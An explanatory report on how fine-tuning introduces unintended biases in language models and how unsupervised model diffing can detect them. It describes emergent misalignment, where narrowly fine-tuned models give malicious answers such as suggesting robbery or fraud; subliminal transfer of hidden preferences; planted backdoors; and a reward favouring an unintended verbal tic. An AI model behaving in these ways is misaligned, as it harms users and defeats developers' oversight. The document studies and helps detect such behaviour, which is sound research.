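# Detecting off-target behavioural biases in fine-tuned language models with unsupervised methods

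## What is an off-target bias, and what does it mean to search for one without labels?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first train the model on an enormous quantity of text. Then they usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on something much smaller, such as a few thousand good answers or a set of problems with a score attached. Fine-tuning mostly does what the developer wanted, but it can also change how the model behaves on questions the training didn't cover. An off-target bias is a change of this kind, a systematic preference or tendency that fine-tuning introduced or strengthened and that the developer did not intend. "Bias" here means any lean in one direction, including social prejudice and a preference for a particular brand.

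*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists several real cases of off-target bias. Training on a dataset of business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, and training on a list of outdated bird names made a model answer as if it were the nineteenth century.

Suppose a shop runs its support assistant on a chat model whose weights anyone can download. Customers complain that the answers ramble, so the shop fine-tunes the model on a few thousand short replies, and the answers get shorter. But when customers ask for a recommendation, the assistant now names one brand in 6% of its answers, up from 2.5%. Nobody at the shop asked for that change. It is also easy to miss, because someone reading forty of these answers would see the brand two or three times instead of once.

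In this example, the *base model* is the chat model as the shop downloaded it. It had already been trained extensively, but "base" only means "before the fine-tuning under study". The *fine-tuned model* is the same model after that fine-tuning, and the *intended change* is brevity.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with model answers, and training makes those answers more likely. In preference training, people or another model mark which of two answers is better, and training shifts the model towards the preferred kind. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

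The last two overlap. The best-known form of preference training fits a separate "reward model" to human rankings and then runs reinforcement learning against its scores, while a newer method, direct preference optimization, uses neither (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, sorts the methods by what evaluates the output. In this scheme, supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste using a learned judge, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches judgment using a program, such as a unit test.

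Instead of retraining the whole model, many developers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a small correction to it. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* writes the result as W′ = W + γBA, where γ is a constant and the matrices B and A together hold far fewer numbers than W. Thinking Machines found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on the small and medium datasets typical of this kind of work, so the shop would probably use it. LoRA also makes later investigation easier because everything the training changed is in a small separate file.

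### What there is to measure

The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formula for turning logits into probabilities. Token i, with logit zᵢ, gets probability exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Commercial services that expose any of these values tend to return the logarithms of the largest few probabilities. These show which other tokens the model was likely to produce, while an answer shows only the tokens that were sampled.

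Activations are the vectors of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token position. A single vector mixes many things, so it is hard for a person to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature matches something a person can name. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once, which shows which features they share and which belong to only one of them. Researchers test whether a feature causes a behaviour by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations, or suppressing one, while the model writes and checking whether the text changes.

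A *model organism* is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known odd behaviour, so that they can check whether a detection method finds it. For instance, *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) used a version of Google's Gemma fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman. An *LLM judge* is a language model that scores or labels other models' outputs when there are too many for people to read. An *auditing agent* is a language model that runs the investigation itself, choosing prompts and using tools.

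### A definition

Take a class of related prompts c, such as requests for a product recommendation, and a behaviour b that someone can measure, such as naming the brand. Write P(b | c, M) for how often model M shows b on prompts from c. The shift is

Δ(b, c) = P(b | c, fine-tuned) − P(b | c, base).

For the shop, this is 6% − 2.5% = 3.5 percentage points. A negative shift is just as interesting, because a model can also learn to avoid a brand.

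An estimate of P(b | c, M) depends on the prompts and the scoring method as well as on the model. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, group prompts by meaning and define a model's behaviour on a group as the equally weighted average over its prompts. Ye and colleagues sample answers from the model, have an LLM judge give each a score of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 for how clearly it shows the behaviour, and average the scores.

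The measured size of a bias also depends on how broadly c is defined. If one customer in twenty asks for a recommendation and the brand never comes up otherwise, the same bias is a shift of less than 0.2 percentage points across all the assistant's traffic.

A shift is an off-target bias if it is larger than chance variation in the sampled answers would produce and lies outside the intended change. For the first condition, Ye and colleagues count a behaviour as induced only if the fine-tuned model's score exceeds the upper end of a 95% confidence interval around the base model's score. A search that tries hundreds of behaviours will still report some shifts that are due to chance, and their expected share of the reported findings is called the false discovery rate. The second condition excludes the fall in answer length at the shop, which is probably far larger than the shift in brand mentions,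 because the shop wanted shorter answers. Measuring the two models cannot settle this condition, so somebody has to say what the training was for.

### Three things it is not

Fine-tuning can also make a model less capable, which is different from giving it a bias. The shop's assistant has lost a capability if it can no longer work out a delivery date, but it has acquired a bias if it can still compare ten kettles and leans towards one maker. Türkoğlu describes the "alignment tax" that OpenAI's researchers found when they trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, on human preferences. Scores fell on some public language tests, and part of the loss, including in translation, remained after they adjusted the method. In practice, the two can be hard to separate. When Kempf and colleagues compared their Gemma organism with its original, they found shorter, thinner answers and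 some outright failures, which could be classed as either lost capability or bias.

A bias that the base model already had is also outside the definition, however objectionable, because the subtraction removes it. If the downloaded model had already named the brand in 6% of answers, the shift would be zero and a comparison would not detect it. In the shop's actual case, the base model sometimes named the brand and fine-tuning made it do so more often, so only the increase counts as off-target bias.

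The third related concept is the planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model on purpose, usually to appear only when a particular trigger is present. It differs from an off-target bias because it is intended, but the model itself may carry no trace of that intent. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), which describes a method for finding features that one model has and another lacks, says that the method does not determine whether a developer trained in such a feature deliberately or it emerged from the data by accident. Strange behaviour is not necessarily a sign of sabotage, since *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) shows that ordinary training on documents can tie two behaviours together so that later fine-tuning on one brings out the other. A method that finds either backdoors or off-target biases will often find the other too, and working out which it has found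 requires separate investigation.

### Why benchmarks miss it

The usual way to check a new model is to run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions scored in a fixed way. Kempf and colleagues point out that such evaluations can only detect what they were designed to measure. The shop might test accuracy, politeness and length, but it would not have a test for that one brand unless it already suspected a bias involving it, and forming that suspicion would be most of the work of finding the bias.

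A benchmark can miss a change even when it covers roughly the right subject. Pope and colleagues took a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and edited its weights directly to rewrite ten facts, a much narrower modification than most fine-tuning. The edited model scored almost exactly as before on standard yes-or-no questions about personality and values. But its longer answers digressed into the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union (one of the edits concerned Tirana, the Albanian capital), described entertainers as political figures, and more often endorsed dominance or justified harm. The yes-or-no format had cut the answers off before any of this could appear.

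Reading the training data, guessing the side effect and writing a test for it looks like a poor safeguard on its own, because people often guess wrong. Ye and colleagues tested this with 64 datasets, some more surprising than others. In 63% of trials, machine-learning researchers correctly picked out a behaviour that the data induced, where guessing would have given 50%. A leading language model managed 86%. The datasets came from a collection designed to be surprising, so the effects of everyday data may be easier to predict.

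### What "unsupervised" leaves to the user

The alternative, called model diffing, is to compare the two models and use the differences to decide what to test. Anthropic borrows the idea from software, where a programmer reviewing an update reads only the fifty lines that changed out of a million. The search is unsupervised in that it starts without a specified bias or labelled examples of one. The word "brand" appears nowhere in the set-up, so if it appears in the output, it came from the comparison.

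That is a weaker claim than saying the method finds whatever is wrong, because the user still makes at least three choices, and each can hide a bias completely.

The first is the prompt bank, the fixed set of prompts that both models answer. Pope and colleagues compared a Llama 2 model with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, their procedure proposed 135 differences and confirmed none. On prompts that ask for facts about people and things, it confirmed about 10 of 50 differences between the same two models, mostly vaguer and less accurate answers. In the shop example, a prompt bank full of questions about refunds will never reveal the brand bias.

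The search also depends on the choice of reference model. Comparing the assistant with the chat model it was fine-tuned from isolates the effect of the shop's own training. Comparing it with the base model, a text predictor not yet trained as a chatbot, would make the brand bias hard to find among all the other differences between a chatbot and a text predictor. Comparing it with last month's assistant would miss the bias if that version already had it.

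The results also depend on the judge, whether it is a person or a language model, because the judge decides what counts as the same behaviour and which differences to report. A judge that treats brand names as incidental will miss a bias involving them. Kempf and colleagues warn that LLM judges can be unreliable and advise people to check important findings by hand. The method needs no labels at the start, but a person still has to decide at the end whether a finding is true and whether anyone wanted the behaviour.

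### Who can look at what

The comparisons an investigator can make depend on what they can read. The literature distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but papers define grey-box access differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes logits and some activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for access to server logs and system prompts, with no view of the model's internals. Stating exactly what the investigator can read avoids this confusion.

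Outsiders can mostly see only a model's answers, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes as typical of current third-party evaluations. Internal teams can have full access, but *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that companies are increasingly restricting outside access.

Access to logits is the least settled case. In late 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to several hundred models, returned log-probabilities, for between 5 and 20 tokens at a time. Some of the newest commercial models do not return them. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to drop log-probability requests unless they switch reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow. When J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether the missing log-probabilities were a bug (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*),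 the reply was that Gemini 3 models no longer return them.

The invented shop downloaded its model and has both versions, so it can compare their weights. A shop that fine-tuned through a vendor's service would typically never see the weights. OpenAI is phasing out one such service. It stopped accepting new organisations for self-serve fine-tuning in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing customers after 6 January 2027.

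| Access to | What one can compare | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | The text both models write for the same prompts | Anyone who can query both models, including most outside evaluators |
| Logits | The scores of possible next tokens, often only the top few and as log-probabilities | Whoever runs the weights, and customers of some commercial services |
| Activations | The internal vectors at each layer and token | The developer, anyone running an open-weight model, and occasionally an outside evaluator by special arrangement |
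| Weights | The parameters themselves, before and after training | The developer, and anyone who downloads both versions or fine-tunes an open-weight model |

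## Why does fine-tuning leave preferences that nobody asked for?

The shop's few thousand short replies contained no instruction to recommend one brand. But training changes a model's weights in whatever way makes the wanted answers more likely, and because the same weights produce every other answer, those answers can change too. Researchers have worked out several specific ways these side effects can arise. Each leaves evidence in different places, so knowing them helps in choosing where to search.

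### A reward can favour the wrong detail

OpenAI's models started mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces most of this habit to a reward meant to encourage something else.

Users and staff were the first to notice the problem. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins a few times asked for the word to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't look very alarming, and its cause stayed unknown until GPT-5.4, when staff and users noticed a much bigger one.

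This time OpenAI checked which responses mentioned goblins. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" one had a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation) asking for playful language. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. If the models had picked up an internet fashion, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

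The system prompt explained some of the playfulness, but not why mentions of goblins kept increasing from one model to the next. So OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers with and without creature words that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher. OpenAI had wanted to reward playfulness, and mentioning goblins was apparently an easy way for the model to get a high score.

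OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit did not stay there. As creature words became more common with the prompt, they rose in nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could make this worse. Rewarded answers contain the tic, so the model writes it more often, and then some of the model's answers go into the data for later supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 did contain many goblins and gremlins, and the investigation also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

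OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It launched without the Nerdy personality, but goblins and gremlins still appeared in its output more often than in GPT-5.4's, so OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt to limit these mentions.

There is strong evidence that the reward was a cause, but it comes from comparing answers and tracking rates. OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the reward while keeping everything else the same, so it is hard to say how much of the spread came directly from the reward and how much from the recycled answers.

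This kind of bias should change word frequencies across many unrelated topics, but a detector could easily miss it by testing with the wrong prompts. Suppose mentions of "goblin" doubled from 78 to 156 per 10,000 answers with the Nerdy prompt, and from 1 to 2 per 10,000 without it. A comparison that left out the Nerdy prompt would need well over 100,000 answers from each model to detect the doubling reliably. A developer who has kept the scored answers from training can also check which words the reward favours. OpenAI did this only after people had singled out the word "goblin". An unsupervised search would have had to pick it out from all the other words whose frequency had changed.

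The shop used supervised fine-tuning, but a reward for brevity could have caused a similar problem. Naming one kettle takes fewer words than comparing three, so the reward would favour answers that name only one product.

### Narrow training can generalise broadly

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding requests answered with insecure code. The model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They named this *emergent misalignment*. *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026.

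A referee for the *Nature* paper raised the possibility that hostile language in the insecure code explained the effect. According to the reply in the *Peer Review File*, the researchers had removed comments from the code and filtered out explicit references to security. The words "kill" and "exploit" never appeared, and "payload" appeared five times, always in ordinary function calls.

The most informative control used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. A model trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, so the code can't be the whole explanation. It seems to matter whether the answer harms an unsuspecting user. The misalignment also didn't appear when the researchers put the original examples in the model's prompt instead of training on them.

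The rate of misaligned answers varies a lot. One referee pointed out that models other than GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the study's preregistered questions at most about 3% of the time. Betley and colleagues replied with higher figures from later work by Chua and colleagues. GPT-4.1 reached 48% after training on insecure code, while Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, reached 5% to 18% after training on harmful medical, legal or security advice.

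*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found the same effect after training on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When a GPT-4o trained on bad car advice was asked for ways to make money quickly, its first suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Training on correct advice in the same subjects did not have this effect.

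Their explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text, including unpleasant ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice can make such advice more likely by strengthening a character who would give it. That character also behaves badly in other situations, so the model's behaviour changes on topics far removed from car maintenance.

Wang and colleagues tested this with a sparse autoencoder. They measured which of its 2.1 million features became more active after fine-tuning, then steered the model with each of the 1,000 most promising. Of the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly, the most powerful was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. This is good evidence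 that the feature helps cause the behaviour and isn't just a side effect of it.

The researchers also produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. The grader gave only a score, which contains much less information than a written example, so they take the result as a sign that the model already represented the broad trait and that training could easily bring it out.

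In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously aligned models. They then searched a million web documents for likely origins of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

#### Other explanations

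Emergent misalignment also appears in models without safety training, which is evidence against one *Nature* referee's suspicion that the insecure code was simply undoing GPT-4o's safety training. Wang and colleagues found about as much of it in a GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests as in the safety-trained version. Betley and colleagues also saw it in a model that had not yet been trained as a chatbot, although they had to test that model with coding prompts similar to its training data. Safety training may still offer some protection, since the safety-trained version of o3-mini became less misaligned under reinforcement learning than the version without safety training.

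In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) suggested that LoRA might be partly responsible. LoRA's rank limits how many independent directions its correction to a weight matrix can have. A very low rank may not let the model change much, while a high rank gives it room to learn insecure coding as a separate skill. At intermediate ranks, the easiest solution may be to strengthen a character that the model can already imitate, so misalignment should peak there.

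Cundy tested 18 ranks from 2 to 512 on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, with three training runs at each rank. Misalignment did peak in the middle, at a rank of around 50, but only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two questions. Some misalignment also remained at high ranks, where the hypothesis says it should disappear. Memory limits forced Cundy to store the model less precisely at ranks above 192, so rank was not the only thing that changed. Later work by Turner and colleagues, which the *Peer Review File* summarises, found emergent misalignment with a rank of 1 and also with full fine-tuning, so LoRA isn't necessary for the effect, though it might change its strength.

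The training data does not need to contain anything harmful, either. Woodruff, in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers expressing unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture. The model then gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the original evaluation questions. Training on popular tastes, expressed in the same contexts and just as forcefully, caused notably less misalignment. Checking the unpopular dataset for dangerous advice would have turned up nothing, which is one reason side effects are hard to predict from training data. A commenter on the post asked whether the model had become evil or had just learned to say unpopular things. The main comparison, between unpopular and popular tastes, doesn't settle this because many evil statements are also unpopular.

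#### What a detector could find

After narrow training of this kind, a detector should find small changes across many subjects. These may be easy to miss in a small sample of answers, especially if all the questions are closely related to the training task. Open-ended questions about opinions, advice and wishes are more likely to reveal them.

The model's activations may reveal the problem with less bad training data than its answers do. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect training examples, the model gave misaligned answers only once 25% of the health advice was incorrect or 75% of the code was insecure. The toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active when 5% of the examples were bad. In a separate test, they ranked features using prompts from the fine-tuning data instead of questions designed to reveal misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm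 features still ranked in the top 100, but someone would have to read the list and realise that they mattered.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives two more reasons to look at activations. The activation changes that fine-tuning caused on training prompts overlapped considerably with those on evaluation prompts. The models' activations before narrow fine-tuning also helped predict which questions would get misaligned answers afterwards. But some of the change from fine-tuning may only reflect a concept that all the training samples share, so a large change does not necessarily mean the model has a bias.

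### Traits can pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model, the student, on answers written by another, the teacher. The student can pick up preferences from the teacher even when the answers seem unrelated to those preferences. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*.

Their best-known experiment is simple, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe a close replication in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They tell the teacher in its system prompt that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the system prompt about cats. Then they ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is. In some cases, it answers "cat" much more often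 than before, even though it was fine-tuned only on numbers.

This could happen to the shop if it had its own chat model write the short replies. Suppose the chat model's system prompt promoted a particular brand when it wrote them, and the shop then deleted every reply that mentioned the brand. Training on the remaining replies could still pass on some of the preference.

#### Why a shared starting model matters

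Cloud and colleagues found that transfer worked when the teacher and student started from the same model, and failed between independently initialised models. They explained this with an argument about gradients, the directions in which training moves the weights. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give a compact version, which also applies to ordinary neural networks:

1. The teacher and student start with the same weights, θ₀. Training gives the teacher a trait and moves its weights by Δ, to θ₀ + Δ.
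2. This also changes the teacher's outputs on unrelated prompts. For a small Δ, the change is about JΔ, where J is a matrix that describes how sensitive each output is to each weight.
3. The student is still at θ₀, so the difference between its outputs and the teacher's is also about JΔ. A training step to reduce the difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ.
4. The overlap between this step and the teacher's original change is Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖², which is never negative.

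So if the teacher's change has any effect on the unrelated outputs, the student's first step is partly in the same direction as that change. If the teacher acquired its trait through a single gradient step, the student's first step will also move the student towards that trait.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b. Its output on number prompts is a + b, and its liking for cats is a. Training the teacher to like cats raises its a by 1, so its number output also rises by 1. We then train the student to match that output. Because the output depends equally on both weights, gradient descent raises each by 0.5, even though only a changed in the teacher. The student's liking for cats therefore rises half as much as the teacher's did. In an independently trained model, liking for cats might depend on −a instead, and the same training would make the student like cats less.

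The argument's guarantee covers only the first training step, while real training involves thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the overlap lasts. They trained a small teacher network to recognise handwritten digits, with three extra outputs that played no part in this task. They then trained a student with the same initial weights as the teacher to copy only those three outputs on images of random noise.

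The student recognised 55% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. Of its training steps, 78% overlapped with the direction that improves digit recognition, although the overlap was usually tiny. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part from each step, accuracy fell to about 10%, but the student still copied the three outputs as well as before. In this small network, these tiny but frequent overlaps therefore accounted for the transfer.

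Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derived a similar result and found that transfer in their small networks required the teacher and student to start from the same weights. Zhang and Chen found that even with a shared start, transfer weakened once the teacher had moved too far from the starting weights. Transfer also depends on how much of the teacher's change is visible in the outputs the student copies. A small convolutional network passed on almost none of a hidden error from another task when the student could copy only its outputs for an ordinary digit-recognition task.

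#### What happens in language models

The gradient argument doesn't fully explain the cat experiment, because the system prompt changes the teacher's behaviour without changing its weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) suggest another explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the system prompt has much the same effect as adding a particular vector to the teacher's activations. Training on the teacher's numbers then causes a similar shift in the student.

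Several tests support this. Adding the student's vector to the original model made it express the preference without fine-tuning. Reversing the student's shift along that vector removed more than half of the preference. The vectors for some animals, such as raccoons and giraffes, could not steer the original model, and preferences for those animals did not transfer.

Researchers disagree about how far subliminal learning depends on LoRA. Nief and colleagues found that the effect peaked at intermediate ranks, much as Cundy found for emergent misalignment, and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It was strongest at rank 8 for cats but at rank 64 for eagles, so there was no single rank to avoid. Blank and colleagues also saw the effect only with LoRA, and reported that it needed an adaptive optimiser, a training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight.

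Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found counterexamples to all of these requirements. They produced subliminal learning in Pythia-160M, a small open model, using full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent. They also transferred preferences between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures.

A shared starting model still made a large difference when students trained on numbers sampled from the teacher. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students became more likely to name the chosen animal than any of the control students, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When the teacher and student differed in both starting weights and training data order, only 19% of students passed the same test, and their median gain was 0.8 points. But when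 students learned from the teacher's token probabilities instead of its sampled numbers, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage.

Neither LoRA nor a shared starting model therefore seems necessary in every case. But Tang and colleagues did most of their detailed work on much smaller models than the others used, so the effects may not be the same size in a modern chatbot.

It is also unclear what in the numbers carries the preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher as almost a random network, so that only a student with the same starting weights can recover the right trait from its particular outputs. This would explain why shuffling the numbers stopped the transfer in earlier experiments. But Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with randomly drawn numbers that matched only how often each number came first in the teacher's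 sequences. This preserved 40–92% of the transfer in the Pythia family of models, but only 5–36% in the OLMo family. What carries the preference may therefore vary between models.

The amount of data matters too. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) attributes the need for large datasets to the randomness of sampled answers. Students can recover the teacher's direction from hundreds of examples if they learn from its full probabilities. They need many more if they see only sampled text, and new examples help more than repeating old ones. A few thousand replies might therefore transmit less than the 10,000 used in the cat experiments, but no safe number is known.

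#### What a detector could find

Searching the training data for brand names or animals won't help, because filtering has already removed them. If Blank and colleagues are right, it makes more sense to look for a consistent shift in the activations, including on unrelated prompts. LoRA may also leave a trace in the weights. Nief and colleagues found that at ranks below 64, the strongest direction in the learned correction alone reproduced most of the effect.

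An investigator should also use the same system prompt as in training. Nief and colleagues trained student models on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt. At rank 32, the students mentioned wolves in 50% of their answers when tested with the same prompt but only 13% with an empty one, compared with 9% for the original model. The gap was even larger when the students were trained with a different system prompt. An investigator who compared the shop's models without its usual instructions could miss most of a bias like this.

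### Earlier habits can weaken

A chat model's tendency to give detailed answers, ask clarifying questions or add warnings mostly comes from earlier fine-tuning. New training can weaken these habits, either by pushing against them directly or by no longer reinforcing them. The less detailed answers from Kempf and colleagues' Gemma model may be an example.

There is less direct evidence for this process than for the others. Vetter and colleagues found that training on misaligned data suppressed features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant, while strengthening the villainous ones. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in the written reasoning of o3-mini. The original model often referred to its role as ChatGPT. After they rewarded it for wrong answers, it sometimes described itself as another character, such as a "bad boy". They also found that GPT-4o became mildly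 incoherent and misaligned after only 5–10 steps of fine-tuning on harmless text written by people.

Further training can reverse some of these changes just as quickly. Wang and colleagues needed only a few hundred good examples to restore normal behaviour in a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Correct health advice worked even though it was unrelated to code. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than one retrained on secure code, so the advice seems to have suppressed the broad misalignment without fully undoing the original training.

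It can be hard to tell whether fine-tuning has strengthened a bad character or weakened the helpful one, because both could lead to the same answers. The steering experiments show that strengthening a villainous feature is enough to cause misalignment in an otherwise unchanged model. They don't rule out that a weaker assistant identity also contributes.

The shop's brand problem could also have started with the model losing an earlier behaviour. The original chat model might have answered "Which kettle should I buy?" by explaining what to look for or asking about the customer's budget. Brevity training would discourage such answers and leave room for little more than a product name. In that case, mentions of competing brands should have risen as well. If only one brand became more common, the loss of detail can't be the full explanation.

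As another check, the shop could fine-tune a second model on the same number of equally short replies from a source with no known connection to the brand. Tang and colleagues used controls of this kind in their number experiments. Long training damaged the general language ability of both groups of students, but the control students did not acquire the animal preference, so the damage alone did not explain the preference.

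A detector for weakened habits has to check what has become less common. Wang and colleagues ranked features by how much their activation increased, which was a sensible way to find a strengthened persona but would miss a suppressed one. Similarly, a comparison of the shop's answers that listed only new words and behaviours would miss that the assistant has stopped asking about the customer's budget.

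## Can a bias be found by comparing the two models' answers?

The most direct way to compare two models is to give them the same prompts and look for consistent differences in their answers. Reading the answers is the hard part. A thousand prompts produce two thousand answers, and nearly every pair differs somehow, because even a single model words its answer differently each time.

Researchers now use language models to do most of this reading. Some choose a set of prompts in advance and analyse all the answers together. Others let an auditing agent write its own prompts and follow up on anything odd.

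### Asking a language model to list the differences

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early system for finding differences between two models' answers. It calls each difference a "vibe" and treats it as an axis, such as formal to friendly. GPT-4o reads a few pairs of answers at a time and suggests axes. Two other language models then judge which answer in each pair is further along each axis. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and if swapping the answers changes its verdict, its vote counts as a tie. The system drops any axis on which the judges agree too little or the two models barely differ. It then looks for new axes in the pairs where the existing ones misidentify which model wrote which answer. On real user conversations, the final axes distinguished Llama-3-70B's answers from GPT-4's with 80% accuracy.

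Dunlap and colleagues also ran VibeCheck on answers by people and by GPT-3.5 that 200 human annotators had already studied. It found most of the differences the annotators had listed, but missed GPT-3.5's tendency to make up facts. Dunlap and colleagues think this is probably because GPT-4o read the answers, and GPT models themselves have this weakness. The shop could have the same problem if the language model it used to read the answers also favoured the brand.

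Kempf and colleagues adapted this design in February 2026. Their pipeline works like this:

1. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. A third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads each prompt with its two answers and lists the differences. For each one, it notes which model shows the property more strongly.
2. The pipeline replaces "Model A" and "Model B" in these descriptions with a neutral placeholder. It then turns each description into a vector that represents its meaning and groups nearby vectors into clusters.
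3. Gemini reads each cluster and writes a single hypothesis for it, such as "Provides short and concise answers".
4. The pipeline looks up which model each description in the cluster originally referred to, and the majority decides the direction of the hypothesis. If the majority is smaller than 65%, it discards the cluster.

The placeholder in step 2 helps to remove chance differences. Suppose Model A happens to be funnier in fifty pairs and Model B in fifty others. If the models' names were left in, these pairs could form two clusters, each of which would look like a consistent difference. Replacing the names with the placeholder puts the pairs in one cluster with no clear direction, which step 4 discards.

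An LLM judge then checks the surviving hypotheses against individual pairs of answers, in random order and without being told which model each hypothesis refers to. It first uses the original answers, to remove unsupported hypotheses, and then answers to 500 new prompts.

The pipeline would easily detect the shop's length change, because the reading model would mention it for almost every pair. The brand is harder to detect. Even if all 1,000 prompts asked for a recommendation, only about 60 of the fine-tuned model's answers would name it, against 25 of the base model's. For many of those pairs, the reading model might write that the two answers recommend different products, which is also true of hundreds of pairs that don't involve the brand. These descriptions could end up in one large cluster with no direction, which the pipeline would discard, so it would miss the brand.

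### Counting features with a reader model

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) finds candidate differences by counting the features that appear in each model's answers. A separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes every answer, and a sparse autoencoder trained on the reader's activations identifies which features the answer contains. The method needs only the text of the answers, so it works even when the two models being compared are closed.

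The SAE has 65,536 features. The method counts a feature as present in an answer if its activation is above zero on any token. It then subtracts the base model's share of answers with the feature from the fine-tuned model's. If a feature for clarifying questions is present in 30% of the base model's answers and 10% of the fine-tuned model's, the difference is −20 percentage points. A language model then relabels the features with the largest differences, based on examples, and combines them into hypotheses.

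When Kempf and colleagues tested this method against their own pipeline, they gave the reader the prompt as well as the answer, but still counted only the features that were active on the answer. Jiang and colleagues had given the reader only the answer, whose meaning can depend on the prompt. For example, "Yes, you should do it" means something very different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?"

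Counting doesn't require a language model to decide what is worth mentioning, and it is also cheaper. Jiang and colleagues found that generating hypotheses with language models alone cost 2 to 8 times as much, partly because their method can process a model's answers once and reuse the result in every later comparison.

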